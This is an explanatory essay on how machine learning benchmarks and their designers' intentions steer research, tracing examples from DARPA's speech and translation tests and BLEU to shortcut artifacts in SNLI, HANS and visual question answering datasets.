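# How the intentions of benchmark designers steer machine learning research

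## What a benchmark is and how its design becomes other people's research goals

A machine learning benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which many research groups use to compare their systems. In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, programs learn abilities from examples, so their makers usually cannot tell how good they are by reading the code and have to test them. Shared tests became popular in the late 1980s, and Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes competition for the top score as the main way the field has advanced.

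Benchmark designers influence what other researchers work on. They usually want to encourage some property, such as robustness or the ability to reason, and hope that researchers trying to raise the score will build systems that have it. Sometimes this happens, but in other cases researchers raise the score in a way the designer didn't anticipate, and their systems lack the property. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) argues that even the technical choices in a benchmark express values, and cites Bommasani's view of evaluation as a force for change.

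### The parts of a benchmark

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a combination of data and a metric that represents some task or ability and that a community has adopted as a shared basis for comparing methods. A test steers other people's research only if they use it. Its designer decides on the task, the data, the held-out test set, the leaderboard and the scoring rule.

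Suppose a designer wants software that keeps mushroom pickers safe. She sets the task of classifying a mushroom as "edible" or "poisonous" from one photograph. If she had asked for the species, or let the system request a picture of the underside, she would have given other researchers a different problem. She collects 1,000 photographs that volunteers took in one country in one autumn, and experts label them.

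She publishes 900 photographs for training and keeps back 100 as a held-out test set, which the builders of the systems do not get to see. If she picks these 100 at random, a system only has to handle more pictures of the same kind. Taking them from another country instead introduces a distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is tested on, and researchers will then have to work on that as well.

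MNIST, published in 1998, is a set of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. In its source material, Census Bureau employees had written the training digits and high school students had written the test digits. As Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan relate in the textbook chapter *Datasets*, MNIST's makers mixed the two groups so that a score would reflect only learning, not also the ability to cope with a different population of writers. This was sensible at the time, but it meant that researchers got no credit for handling distribution shift on one of the most popular tests in computer vision.

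The leaderboard is the public table of scores, and the designer decides how often teams may submit and how much they learn from each submission. On Kaggle, a platform for machine learning contests, organisers compute the running ranking on one held-out set and the final ranking on another, which they use only once. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) describe this setup in a study of more than a hundred contests. For language models, the designer also chooses the harness, which is the software around a model during a test that sets its memory, tools and number of attempts.

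That leaves the scoring rule. Of the 100 test mushrooms, 80 are edible and 20 poisonous, and two teams each submit a system.

| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edible mushrooms labelled correctly (of 80) | 79 | 66 |
| Poisonous mushrooms labelled correctly (of 20) | 12 | 20 |
| Rule 1: share of correct answers (higher is better) | 91% | 86% |
| Rule 2: penalty points, 10 for calling a poisonous mushroom edible and 1 for the reverse (lower is better) | 81 | 14 |

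System A wins under the first rule and System B under the second, although the systems and photographs are the same. A program can also do well under either rule without using the photographs. One that always answers "edible" gets 80% under the first rule, and one that always answers "poisonous" gets 80 penalty points under the second, few enough to beat System A.

Real scoring rules have similar oddities. ImageNet is a very large collection of labelled web photographs, and in an annual contest from 2010 to 2017, systems sorted a subset of them into 1,000 categories. Many pictures show several things but carry only one label, so the organisers allowed five guesses and counted an answer as right if the label was among them. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) gives the example of a picture of a miniature schnauzer. A system that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger,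 pirate, shovel and fan gets full marks, while one that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets none, even if the dog is sitting in a street.

### How a score and an intention come apart

The intended property is what the designer wants a high score to show, which in the example is the ability to tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones. Suppose the volunteers photographed poisonous mushrooms on the ground and edible ones in a basket. The basket is an artifact, a feature of the test that lets a system score well without having the intended property. A system that learns to look for baskets has found a shortcut, a method or learned habit that exploits an artifact. This can happen without anyone on the team planning it, because training picks up whatever predicts the label. The held-out test set does not protect against this if the same volunteers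 took its pictures.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the intended property. One way to assess it, taken from the social sciences, is to check whether tests of the same thing agree with one another more than they agree with tests of something else. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this idea to 56 benchmarks and 53 language models. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared concept did (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). The accuracy score of BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, ranked models more as reasoning tests do than as other bias tests do. The right answer to a BBQ question is often that one cannot tell from the situation described, so a model may fail because of prejudice or poor reasoning.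 Desai and colleagues stress that low agreement does not prove that a test is bad, since a concept such as safety may have several aspects that vary independently.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim at it. In the mushroom example, if one team tries one system, the score may be fairly informative about how well the system understands mushrooms, but if 500 teams compete and only the best score gets attention, the systems that exploit the baskets will rank highest.

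How strongly the law applies has to be tested. Researchers have evaluated models on popular test sets tens of thousands of times, which according to textbook theory should have made the scores worthless. But Barocas and colleagues report that when researchers used the original procedures to collect new test images for ImageNet and a smaller image benchmark, accuracy fell but the ranking of the models largely held. So repeated use of the same images seems to have done less damage than statisticians feared. The result is less reassuring about artifacts, because images collected in the same way may share them.

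### The channels of influence

A researcher with a new method needs something to compare it with, and a benchmark supplies the data, a scoring rule and a list of earlier results. Some of the senior language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered a field so small that everybody knew each other. As the field grew, benchmarks became a way to keep track of progress. Benchmark results can also overturn a prejudice. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher, recalls in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, carried a stigma until it produced striking results on a benchmark that the community understood. But the choice of benchmark favours some methods over others. In the 1960s, chess drew AI researchers towards deep search through possible moves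 and away from other problems, according to a history that Raji and colleagues cite.

Researchers follow benchmarks partly for convenience and partly because of pressure to publish. Freiesleben and Zezulka use Hardt's phrase "iron rule" for the expectation that a new method must beat the best existing score. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson et al., 2025) quotes Koch and Peterson to show that if only record accuracy gets a paper into a prestigious venue, the safest course is to refine methods that already work. Over time, researchers can come to treat the benchmark as the problem itself. Orr and Kang (2024) find it nearly impossible to conceive of a recognised machine learning task apart from the benchmarks that define it.

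Prizes work faster, and the Netflix Prize is the best-known example. In 2006 the film rental company released about 100 million customer ratings and offered a million dollars for better predictions of ratings it had kept secret. Over nearly three years, 5,169 teams made 44,014 submissions. The contest established the worth of matrix factorization, a method that describes each customer and each film by a few numbers inferred from the ratings. Researchers had proposed it for film recommendation as early as 1998. Barocas and colleagues attribute part of the contest's popularity to its form, since the data were just a large table and entrants needed no knowledge of film or psychology. They add that such expertise might have mattered if Netflix had asked for explanations or stressed good predictions for customers with few ratings. Netflix did neither, and researchers spent years on the problem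 as Netflix had posed it.

A funder can use a benchmark to create interest where there was little. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology put more than $6.5 million into a face recognition challenge between 1993 and 1998, to draw researchers to a technology that the Department of Defense wanted. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had already built speech research around shared tests. Private investment can have a similar effect less deliberately. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes how investors direct capital towards high scorers, which makes optimising for benchmarks more valuable. It also includes customers, journalists and regulators in its map of the field, who see published scores but cannot directly observe what a system can do.

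Much of what they see comes from the announcements companies publish when launching a model. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected 231 benchmarks from 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were each used by only one developer. Developers also relabel tests. LiveCodeBench is presented as a test of coding, but developers labelled it as coding in only 53.7% of the announcements that used it. In others, they listed it under reasoning or agent skills.

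GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, was designed for experiments on scalable oversight, which concerns how people can supervise AI systems whose answers they cannot easily check. Developers instead use it to measure how capable their models are, and it is the second most popular benchmark in the sample. At this stage the designer no longer controls how the benchmark is used, and a company's choice of benchmarks guides other people in turn. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) chose part of its material by looking for benchmarks that at least two of five recent release reports cited.

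Developers also drop tests. A benchmark is saturated when top systems score too high for it to distinguish between them. Several leading models have passed 90% on MMLU, a test of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no MMLU score. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) cautions that a developer may also leave out a result because of cost or marketing.

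Benchmark design steers research most directly through training. A developer who knows what a test looks like can train a model on similar tasks, so the designer's choice shapes the model even if nobody has taken up the research question behind it. A worse case is contamination, in which the training data includes test items or close copies of them. This can happen by accident because language models learn from huge collections of web text. Hardt compares a model prepared for a test to a student who has crammed for an exam. Such preparation can change models' ranking as well as their scores, and as a remedy he describes giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them.

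### Whether a finite test can stand for general ability

Many designers aim to measure something broad, such as "language understanding". Raji and colleagues argue that no dataset can do this. They compare these benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world. The museum has rooms for carrots and for tall things, but its door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

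Raji and colleagues argue first that any dataset is finite and made at a particular time and place for a particular purpose, whereas a general ability has no such limits. Second, the samples in these benchmarks were not drawn systematically, so they cannot represent a larger whole as a good opinion poll does. For GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, the designers began with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues and discarded many for practical reasons such as licences and file formats. In a 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% from China. Since adding more tasks or data would not solve the problem, Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks for concrete tasks with a clear scope and study broader abilities by other means, such as error analysis and audits.

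The argument is strong against the claim that a high score *is* general understanding, but weaker against comparisons between models. Rankings on ImageNet carry over to many other image collections, and Desai and colleagues found that tests of knowledge and tests of reasoning rank language models similarly. A narrow test can evidently track something broad, but the BBQ result gives reason to doubt that it is the property in the benchmark's name.

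Validity theory, which psychologists developed for intelligence and school tests, lets researchers treat this as a question of degree. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply a version in which validity belongs to the inference someone draws from a score, not to the test alone. They write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurements M of a set of models F, together with further assumptions A, support an inference I. The researcher states the inference, lists the conditions it needs, gathers evidence for and against each, and then narrows the inference to what the evidence supports.

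With System A's 91% the conclusions get steadily more ambitious:

- **Generalization:** it will label about 91% of further photographs from the same source correctly. This holds if the test pictures are independent of the system, are a random sample from that source, and are numerous enough. A hundred is rather few.
- **Extrapolation:** it will do as well on related tests, such as pictures from another country. This needs evidence that performance is stable across such changes, and the baskets would probably defeat it.
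- **Conceptualization:** it can tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. Here the task, the data and the scoring rule must all capture what that ability involves.
- **Decision:** people should rely on it when they pick mushrooms. The decision rule has to reflect the costs of mistakes, be fair to different groups, and have no harmful effects on the wider system.

For ImageNet, Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that the evidence supports claims about which models are better at classifying images, but does not support treating the error rates as error rates for image classification in general. This is more useful than a blanket verdict because a designer can see which evidence is missing. Validity theory does not by itself explain how a benchmark changes researchers' behaviour. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss that separately and briefly, citing among others an argument that a single dominant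 benchmark favours methods that already suit its quirks, and they leave a full account to future work.

### Four questions for tracing a designer's influence

Tracing how a designer's intention affects research requires answering four separate questions. What did the designer say they wanted? What did the score reward, given the data and scoring rule? What did researchers do to raise it? And what were the results of an independent test that measured the intended property without the same artifacts? If the score rewarded something other than what the designer wanted, the design is flawed, but the flaw may do no harm if researchers never exploit it. A rising score alone can't answer the fourth question, because a shortcut can raise it as much as a real advance can.

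The evidence on the first question is the weakest. Stated intentions come from papers and interviews, and people may tidy them up afterwards, particularly when a benchmark has become famous. In 2009 the makers of ImageNet described its coverage of the image world as the most comprehensive and diverse available. In 2017 their leader, Fei-Fei Li, called the project an attempt to map the entire world of objects, and by 2019 she was describing large-scale object recognition as the "north star" of computer vision. These statements are compatible, but the later ones are more ambitious, and Li made them after the ImageNet contest had helped to transform the field. A paper from the time is usually better evidence of what a designer wanted, though its writers also had to persuade reviewers.

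## Speech recognition and machine translation: tests set by a funder

DARPA set the most influential tests in speech recognition and machine translation, and also paid for much of the research. From the mid-1980s it gave competing teams the same data, scored their systems on unseen material, and used the scores to guide its funding. We know more about its motive than about those of most designers, because critics had described the problem in print long before DARPA found a remedy.

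### Why DARPA wanted numbers

In 1966 ALPAC, a committee of advisers to the US government, reviewed about a decade of work on machine translation. It found that no machine had produced a useful translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that none was "in immediate prospect" (ALPAC, 1966). In a test it cited, people who read Russian physics papers in unedited machine translation read 21% more slowly than people who had human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The committee also reprinted sentences from a 1954 demonstration on simple or selected text. Those sentences were more readable than four systems' translations of an ordinary article on space biology ten years later, so anyone who had judged the field by the demonstration would have been badly misled.

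ALPAC favoured continuing the research for the sake of science, but its report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years, according to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996). ALPAC's chairman, John Pierce of Bell Labs, attacked speech recognition in a 1969 letter. He thought that people understand speech partly by guessing what the speaker is likely to mean, so a general voice typewriter would need a native speaker's command of English. He also wrote that researchers behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers".

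DARPA had few ways of telling whether he was right. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history based on archives and 45 interviews, quotes an account that DARPA commissioned of its own computing programme. Managers who lacked the expertise to assess AI projects judged them by the "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" at grantees' talks. A speech programme in the 1970s had already set a numerical target for a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Pieraccini and Lubensky (2005) describe four systems, one of which, Harpy, came very close to meeting the requirements.

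### The common task framework

According to Koch and Peterson, the DARPA manager Allen Sears, who had only a small budget, proposed a contest in 1985. Teams would transcribe recordings they had never heard, the most accurate would get the grant, and all would have to share their methods. Charles Wayne, who had come from the National Security Agency, organised the first contest in 1987. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) and *Datasets* instead credit Wayne with introducing the scheme. DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of a March 1987 workshop, fits Koch and Peterson's account better, because it names Sears as programme manager and mentions a dress rehearsal that month.

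The scheme became known as the common task framework. DARPA chose the problem and the measure of success, and the standards institute NIST (until 1988 the National Bureau of Standards) prepared the data and ran the tests as a neutral party. Mark Liberman, a linguist who took part in this work, told the 2011 AAAS meeting that the framework began as an attempt to insure against fraud. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, argues that nobody in America could have got funding for any other kind of programme at the time. DARPA's aim was therefore fairly modest. It wanted accuracy that an outsider could verify, on a task with military or commercial uses, and did not ask for a theory of how people understand speech.

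Even so, some of the choices behind the data had little to do with fraud. TIMIT, a dataset DARPA funded in 1986, contains about five hours of speech from 630 people reading ten sentences each. Most of them worked for Texas Instruments, 70% were men and 92% were white. Its makers left a few speakers with foreign accents off the published disc. A team could do well on these recordings with a system that couldn't handle the voices of many Americans. *Datasets* describes the marked racial and demographic biases of early speech recognisers as unsurprising.

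Researchers disliked the tests at first. One told Liberman that being tested was like being in first grade again. But Church recalled that people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. An automatic score let them try a small change, keep it if the score improved, and try another. Orr and Kang report that some laboratories took part in the tests without DARPA money.

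### Word error rate

The score for speech was the word error rate. A program lines up the system's output with a correct transcript and counts the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I). It then divides by the number of words in the transcript (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

In an example from KDnuggets' *The Evolution of Speech Recognition Metrics* (2022), someone says "wake me up at eight twenty five a m" and the system writes "wake me pat eight thirty five a m". The system replaces "up" with "pat", drops "at" and replaces "twenty" with "thirty". That makes three errors in nine spoken words, a word error rate of 33.3%. The rate can exceed 100% if a system inserts enough extra words.

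All three errors count equally, although only the last one makes the alarm go off ten minutes late. Word error rate also ignores punctuation and the way people write numbers. KDnuggets reports that speech recognisers that had matched human transcribers on word error rate did worse than them on the same recordings when the scoring used ordinary written text.

### How statistical methods won

One of the two entrants in the 1987 contest, Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon University, relied on linguistic knowledge written by hand as rules. According to the DARPA proceedings, the university's pronunciation dictionary of that period used more than 150 rules, including one for the way speakers shorten "Columbia" from four syllables to three.

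The other entrant, the company BBN, used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of unseen states, roughly the successive parts of each speech sound. Each state has some probability of leading to another state and of producing a certain kind of acoustic signal. Engineers estimate these probabilities from recordings, and the program then searches for the words most likely to have produced the signal. With enough examples, it can recognize "Columbia" with a syllable missing, without a rule explaining why the syllable is dropped.

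BBN's system won narrowly, which is weak evidence for its approach because the result also depended on the skill of the two laboratories. In 1988 five more teams took part, and according to Koch and Peterson the statistical approach decisively beat the rule-based one. John Makhoul, who helped to build BBN's system, told them that linguists had earlier dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". Carnegie Mellon also moved to hidden Markov models, and its Sphinx-II had the highest accuracy in DARPA's 1992 evaluation. But the university had built the first Sphinx in 1987, so its defeats can't have been the only reason for the move.

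Word error rate suited the statistical approach because it didn't reward explanations of language. The shared recordings that DARPA paid for suited it too, because researchers could train statistical models on them. A team relying on rules could use the recordings to find mistakes, but still had to write new rules to correct them.

The change soon reached research on written language. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, recall that few papers had an evaluation section in the early 1990s, but nearly all did a decade later. Church had helped found a series of workshops for statistical work because he and his colleagues wanted the field to include it. He later wrote that "now there is no longer much room for anything else".

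Error rates fell. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports a lowest error rate of 13.5% in NIST's test on broadcast news, down from 16.2% a year earlier. It is less clear whether systems became equally useful outside the tests. Church and Hestness relay speech researcher Jack Godfrey's observation that performance was far better in academic contests than on the sponsors' real tasks. *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* (Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues, 2021), a paper by researchers at Google, reports that systems with impressive benchmark results still struggled to generalise across uses. A lecture held by the Saras Institute describes large gains in recognition and a smaller gain in knowledge of how people recognise speech, which DARPA had not asked for.

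### BLEU: an automatic score for translation

Scoring translation is harder, because a sentence has many good translations. People can judge a system's output, but this takes time and money. In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM, with some DARPA support, published BLEU. A computer can calculate this score in seconds from the overlap between a system's output and one or more human translations. NIST had begun testing machine translation in 2001, according to its *Benchmark Tests*, and adopted BLEU.

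BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each length from one to four, the program works out the precision, meaning the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a human translation. An n-gram earns credit only as often as it occurs there, so a system gains little by repeating "the". The program then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty (BP), without which a system could score well by translating only the words it was sure of:

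BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

If the output is longer than the human translation, the brevity penalty (BP) is 1. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the human translation and c is the length of the output. Suppose the human translation is "do not eat the red mushrooms in this wood", and two systems each produce eight words.

| | "do eat the red mushrooms in this wood" | "never eat the red mushrooms in these woods" |
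| --- | --- | --- |
| Single words that match | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Two-word runs | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Three-word runs | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Four-word runs | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Geometric mean | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Brevity penalty, e^(1 − 9/8) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| BLEU | 0.77 | 0.46 |

The translation that could poison somebody gets a much better score. This example is a little unfair to BLEU, since its designers meant it for whole test sets, where such accidents may average out, and preferably with several human translations of each sentence. They also had evidence that BLEU's scores had a correlation of 0.99 with English speakers' ratings of five sets of translations, three by commercial systems and two by people. But five sets are very few, and the quality gap between the human and machine translations made a high correlation easier to get.

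In 2003 Franz Och published a method for setting the parameters of a statistical translation system to maximise BLEU or a similar measure directly, and this became standard practice. Training towards a measure can raise the score without raising human ratings, as Google found in 2016 when it gave its neural translation system extra training towards a close relative of BLEU. On English to French, the BLEU score rose from 40.35 to 41.16, while the average human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44.

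BLEU also underrated some kinds of system. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) describes a NIST test of Arabic-to-English translation in which human judges ranked one entry first, though it came sixth by BLEU score. English speakers had helped to produce that entry by choosing among machine-made phrases and editing the result. In a second comparison, human judges rated Systran, a commercial system based on hand-written rules, much higher relative to two statistical systems than its BLEU score implied. One likely reason is that statistical systems pick up the phrasing of their training text, which often resembles the test text, while a rule-based system may express the same meaning in other words. The paper also points out that BLEU hardly constrains the order of the matching pieces, so in the example above, "eat the red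 mushrooms in this wood do" would also get 0.77.

Later evidence comes mainly from WMT, an annual translation contest whose organisers also compare automatic scores with human judgements. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that a few very bad systems in a comparison can make a score look much better at telling good systems apart than it is. *Stop Using BLEU*, the report on the 2022 WMT comparison, found that neural networks trained to predict human ratings agreed with expert judges considerably better than BLEU did. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 and found a growing tendency to rely on BLEU alone, although other researchers had proposed at least 108 scores that they said were better.

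The newer scores can be exploited too, because a system can generate many translations and submit the one with the highest score. In 2025 the WMT organisers warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that did this, and they left the official ranking to human judges. Graham, writing for the OECD, says the usual safeguards at WMT are newly collected documents that the teams have not seen and large numbers of people who judge the output without knowing which system produced it.

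### Ending disputes or delaying ideas

One reading of this history is that the tests rescued two fields from arguments nobody could settle. Church and Hestness remember reviewers giving high marks to papers from their own school of linguistics. They also describe researchers promising funders something more ambitious in each proposal and declaring the previous problems solved. When Church prepared a paper in 1988 on labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, people told him the problem was already solved. But the audience welcomed a program that worked and could stand up to a credible evaluation.

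It is harder to say how much of the later progress came from the tests. In its summary of an article that Wayne wrote with Liberman, AAAI, an association of AI researchers, also mentions steady multiyear funding, larger datasets and faster computers. Statistical methods might have won without the tests, perhaps more slowly. *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (Church and Liberman, 2021) presents the return of these methods as one of several swings of fashion, and as a revival of ideas from the 1950s.

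An opposing view is that the tests held back approaches that scored badly at first. Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan made this case in 1996 in *Towards Increasing Speech Recognition Error Rates*. They argued that existing methods had been tuned for so many years that almost any really new method would do worse, so a field that insisted on lower error rates would suppress innovation. Bourlard and Morgan had been working on neural networks for speech, an approach that became dominant only some fifteen years later. In 2011 Seide, Li and Yu used a deep network to cut the error rate on a standard test of telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%.

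This is suggestive, but the networks of the 1990s also lacked data and computing power. Koch and Peterson cite slow, difficult training among the reasons researchers lost interest in them, and find that several families of methods remained competitive under benchmarking until about 2012. The case for a long delay is weaker still in translation. Two Spanish groups tried neural translation in 1997, five years before BLEU existed, but their systems could handle only very small vocabularies. When Sutskever, Vinyals and Le returned to the idea in 2014, their network scored 34.8 on a standard English to French test, compared with 37.0 for the best existing system. Other researchers took up the idea despite the lower score. In 2016, human judges at WMT ranked the University of Edinburgh's neural systems first or equal first in seven of the eight translation directions it entered, among entries restricted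 to the same training data.

The case that BLEU held back rule-based translation is stronger, since human judges rated its output more highly than BLEU did. There is also evidence that BLEU harmed methods that did get built. In *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021), Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues at Microsoft compared automatic scores with 2.3 million human judgements of 4,380 systems. They concluded that relying on BLEU alone had hindered the development of better models and led to bad decisions about which ones to release.

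## Text inference and questions about images: tests meant to require understanding

DARPA wanted accurate transcripts and translations and did not ask whether the systems understood anything. In 2015 two groups of researchers published large tests, one of text and one of photographs, that they expected to require understanding. Within three years other researchers had shown that a system could get many of the answers right without reading the first sentence or looking at the picture.

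### Does one sentence follow from another?

In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) wanted to find out whether systems that learn from examples, neural networks in particular, could draw such inferences. The standard test sets had fewer than a thousand examples each, far too few to train a neural network. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which had 570,152 sentence pairs.

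About 2,500 people wrote the hypotheses through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

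The designers chose captions to avoid an ambiguity in earlier datasets. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. With a caption, workers could assume that both sentences described the same scene. The designers also asked four more people to label each pair in a sample of about a tenth of the dataset, and at least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs. This agreement was good evidence that the labels were right, but it couldn't show whether a system needed the premise to find them.

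In 2018 two teams tested how well systems could do on natural language inference datasets without seeing the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, whereas always choosing the most common label gets 34.3%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI that draws on more kinds of text, including fiction and telephone conversations, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35% for the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, got 69.0% on SNLI with a neural network. They also found that a system without the premise scored well above the most-common-label score on six of ten inference datasets.

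The classifiers could do this because the workers had found quick ways to write sentences. The easiest way to contradict a caption about somebody doing something is to write that the person is asleep. Of the 108 uses of "sleeping" that Poliak and colleagues counted, 88% were in contradictions, as were all 52 uses of "Nobody". "Cat" also pointed to contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. For entailment, workers replaced a guitar with an "instrument" or a dog with an "animal". For neutral sentences, they added a detail or a reason, so words such as "tall" and "because" pointed to the neutral label. Gururangan and colleagues noticed several of these features in the instructions' own example, which calls dogs "animals", puts them "outdoors" and adds a purpose, "to catch a stick". The designers may therefore have suggested some of the artifacts.

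Some of what a system can guess from the hypothesis alone is not an artifact. In one of the other datasets, a system could tell without a premise that experts are sentient and a campaign is not. Poliak and colleagues treat this as world knowledge, which a system that understands language should have, though it is still not inference from one sentence to another.

To see how much good systems relied on the artifacts, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into "easy" items, which their classifier had got right without the premise, and "hard" items, which it had got wrong. The best of three leading systems scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that the field had overestimated its progress. But 72.7% is about twice what guessing would achieve, and the telltale words are missing or misleading in the hard items, so the systems must have been using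 the premise as well. Samuel Bowman, who had led the work on SNLI, co-wrote the paper.

Deleting the easy items would not have solved the problem. If a designer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then indicates one of the other two labels. Deletion would also remove valid inferences, such as the one from dogs to animals.

### HANS: a test for one family of shortcuts

A system that uses both the premise and the hypothesis may still take a shortcut. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that systems were predicting entailment whenever the words of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. They built a test, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), for three versions of this shortcut.

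| Shortcut: assume entailment if the hypothesis is made of | Premise | Wrong conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| words from the premise, in any order | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| a run of consecutive words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

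The shortcut gives the right answer on half of the 30,000 items and the wrong one on the rest. McCoy and his co-authors trained four systems on MultiNLI, including BERT, a Google network already trained on a huge amount of text and then among the best available. BERT scored about 84% on MultiNLI. On HANS, all four systems were almost always right where the shortcut worked. Where it failed, they mostly scored below 10%, while random guessing would score 50%. BERT got every item wrong that depended on recognizing that "The doctor saw the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer saw the doctor".

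People found the items harder than MultiNLI's. Mechanical Turk workers got 76% right, and three linguists averaged 97%. The workers did about equally well on both halves of the test, so they were probably not using the shortcut.

McCoy and colleagues mostly blame the training data. MultiNLI had 2,158 training examples in which word overlap went with entailment and only 261 in which it didn't, so a system lost little accuracy by relying on overlap. When the researchers added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS, about 8% of the original training set, most of the systems did very well on HANS. It is less clear how much the systems had learned about sentences in general. When the researchers left some sentence types out of the extra training, BERT handled several of them but scored 0% on one, perhaps because it had replaced the old shortcut with a new one about passive sentences. A high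 score on HANS is therefore much better evidence of general learning if the developers haven't trained the system on similar items.

SNLI helped bring neural networks into research on inference, as its designers had hoped. Its flaws also gave researchers a new problem to work on. For example, one method in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) attaches a second classifier to the part of a network that processes the hypothesis. This classifier learns to predict the label from the hypothesis alone, while training adjusts the network to make that prediction harder.

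### Answering questions without looking at the picture

In visual question answering, a system receives a photograph and a question about it in ordinary English. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the task because they thought it would usually require more detailed understanding of the image, and more complex reasoning, than writing a general caption. They also intended it to help people with impaired sight. Since most answers are a few words long, a computer could score them. The dataset had about 250,000 images and 760,000 questions.

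Many of the questions had predictable answers. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, report that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions starting with "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those starting with "How many". "Yes" was right for 87% of questions starting with "Do you see a". The people who wrote the questions were looking at the photographs, and they rarely asked whether a picture contained something, such as a clock tower, unless they could see it.

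Goyal and his co-authors, some of whom had worked on the first dataset, tried to make questions that a system could not answer without looking at the photograph. They showed workers a question, its answer and 24 photographs similar to the original, and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. In the resulting dataset, VQA v2, most questions come with two similar photographs that have different answers. A system that ignores the photographs will give the same answer for both and get at least one wrong.

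The designers then tested systems trained on the old dataset on the new one. The winner of the 2016 VQA contest fell from 60.4% to 54.2%, and a system that saw only the question fell from 48.2% to 41.4%. After training on the whole of the new dataset, the two scored 59.1% and 43.0%. The advantage of seeing the picture had grown from about 12 percentage points to 16, as the designers wanted, but a system could still score more than 40% without it. One reason is that workers found no suitable second photograph for 22% of the questions, because it is hard to find a picture of, for example, a banana that isn't yellow or a woman who is flying.

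### VQA-CP: reversing the usual answers

VQA v2 still had similar answer frequencies in its training and test questions, so learning the usual answers helped a system's score. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) therefore rearranged the existing questions so that the frequencies differed between training and test. They called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors", where a prior is what a system would guess before seeing the picture.

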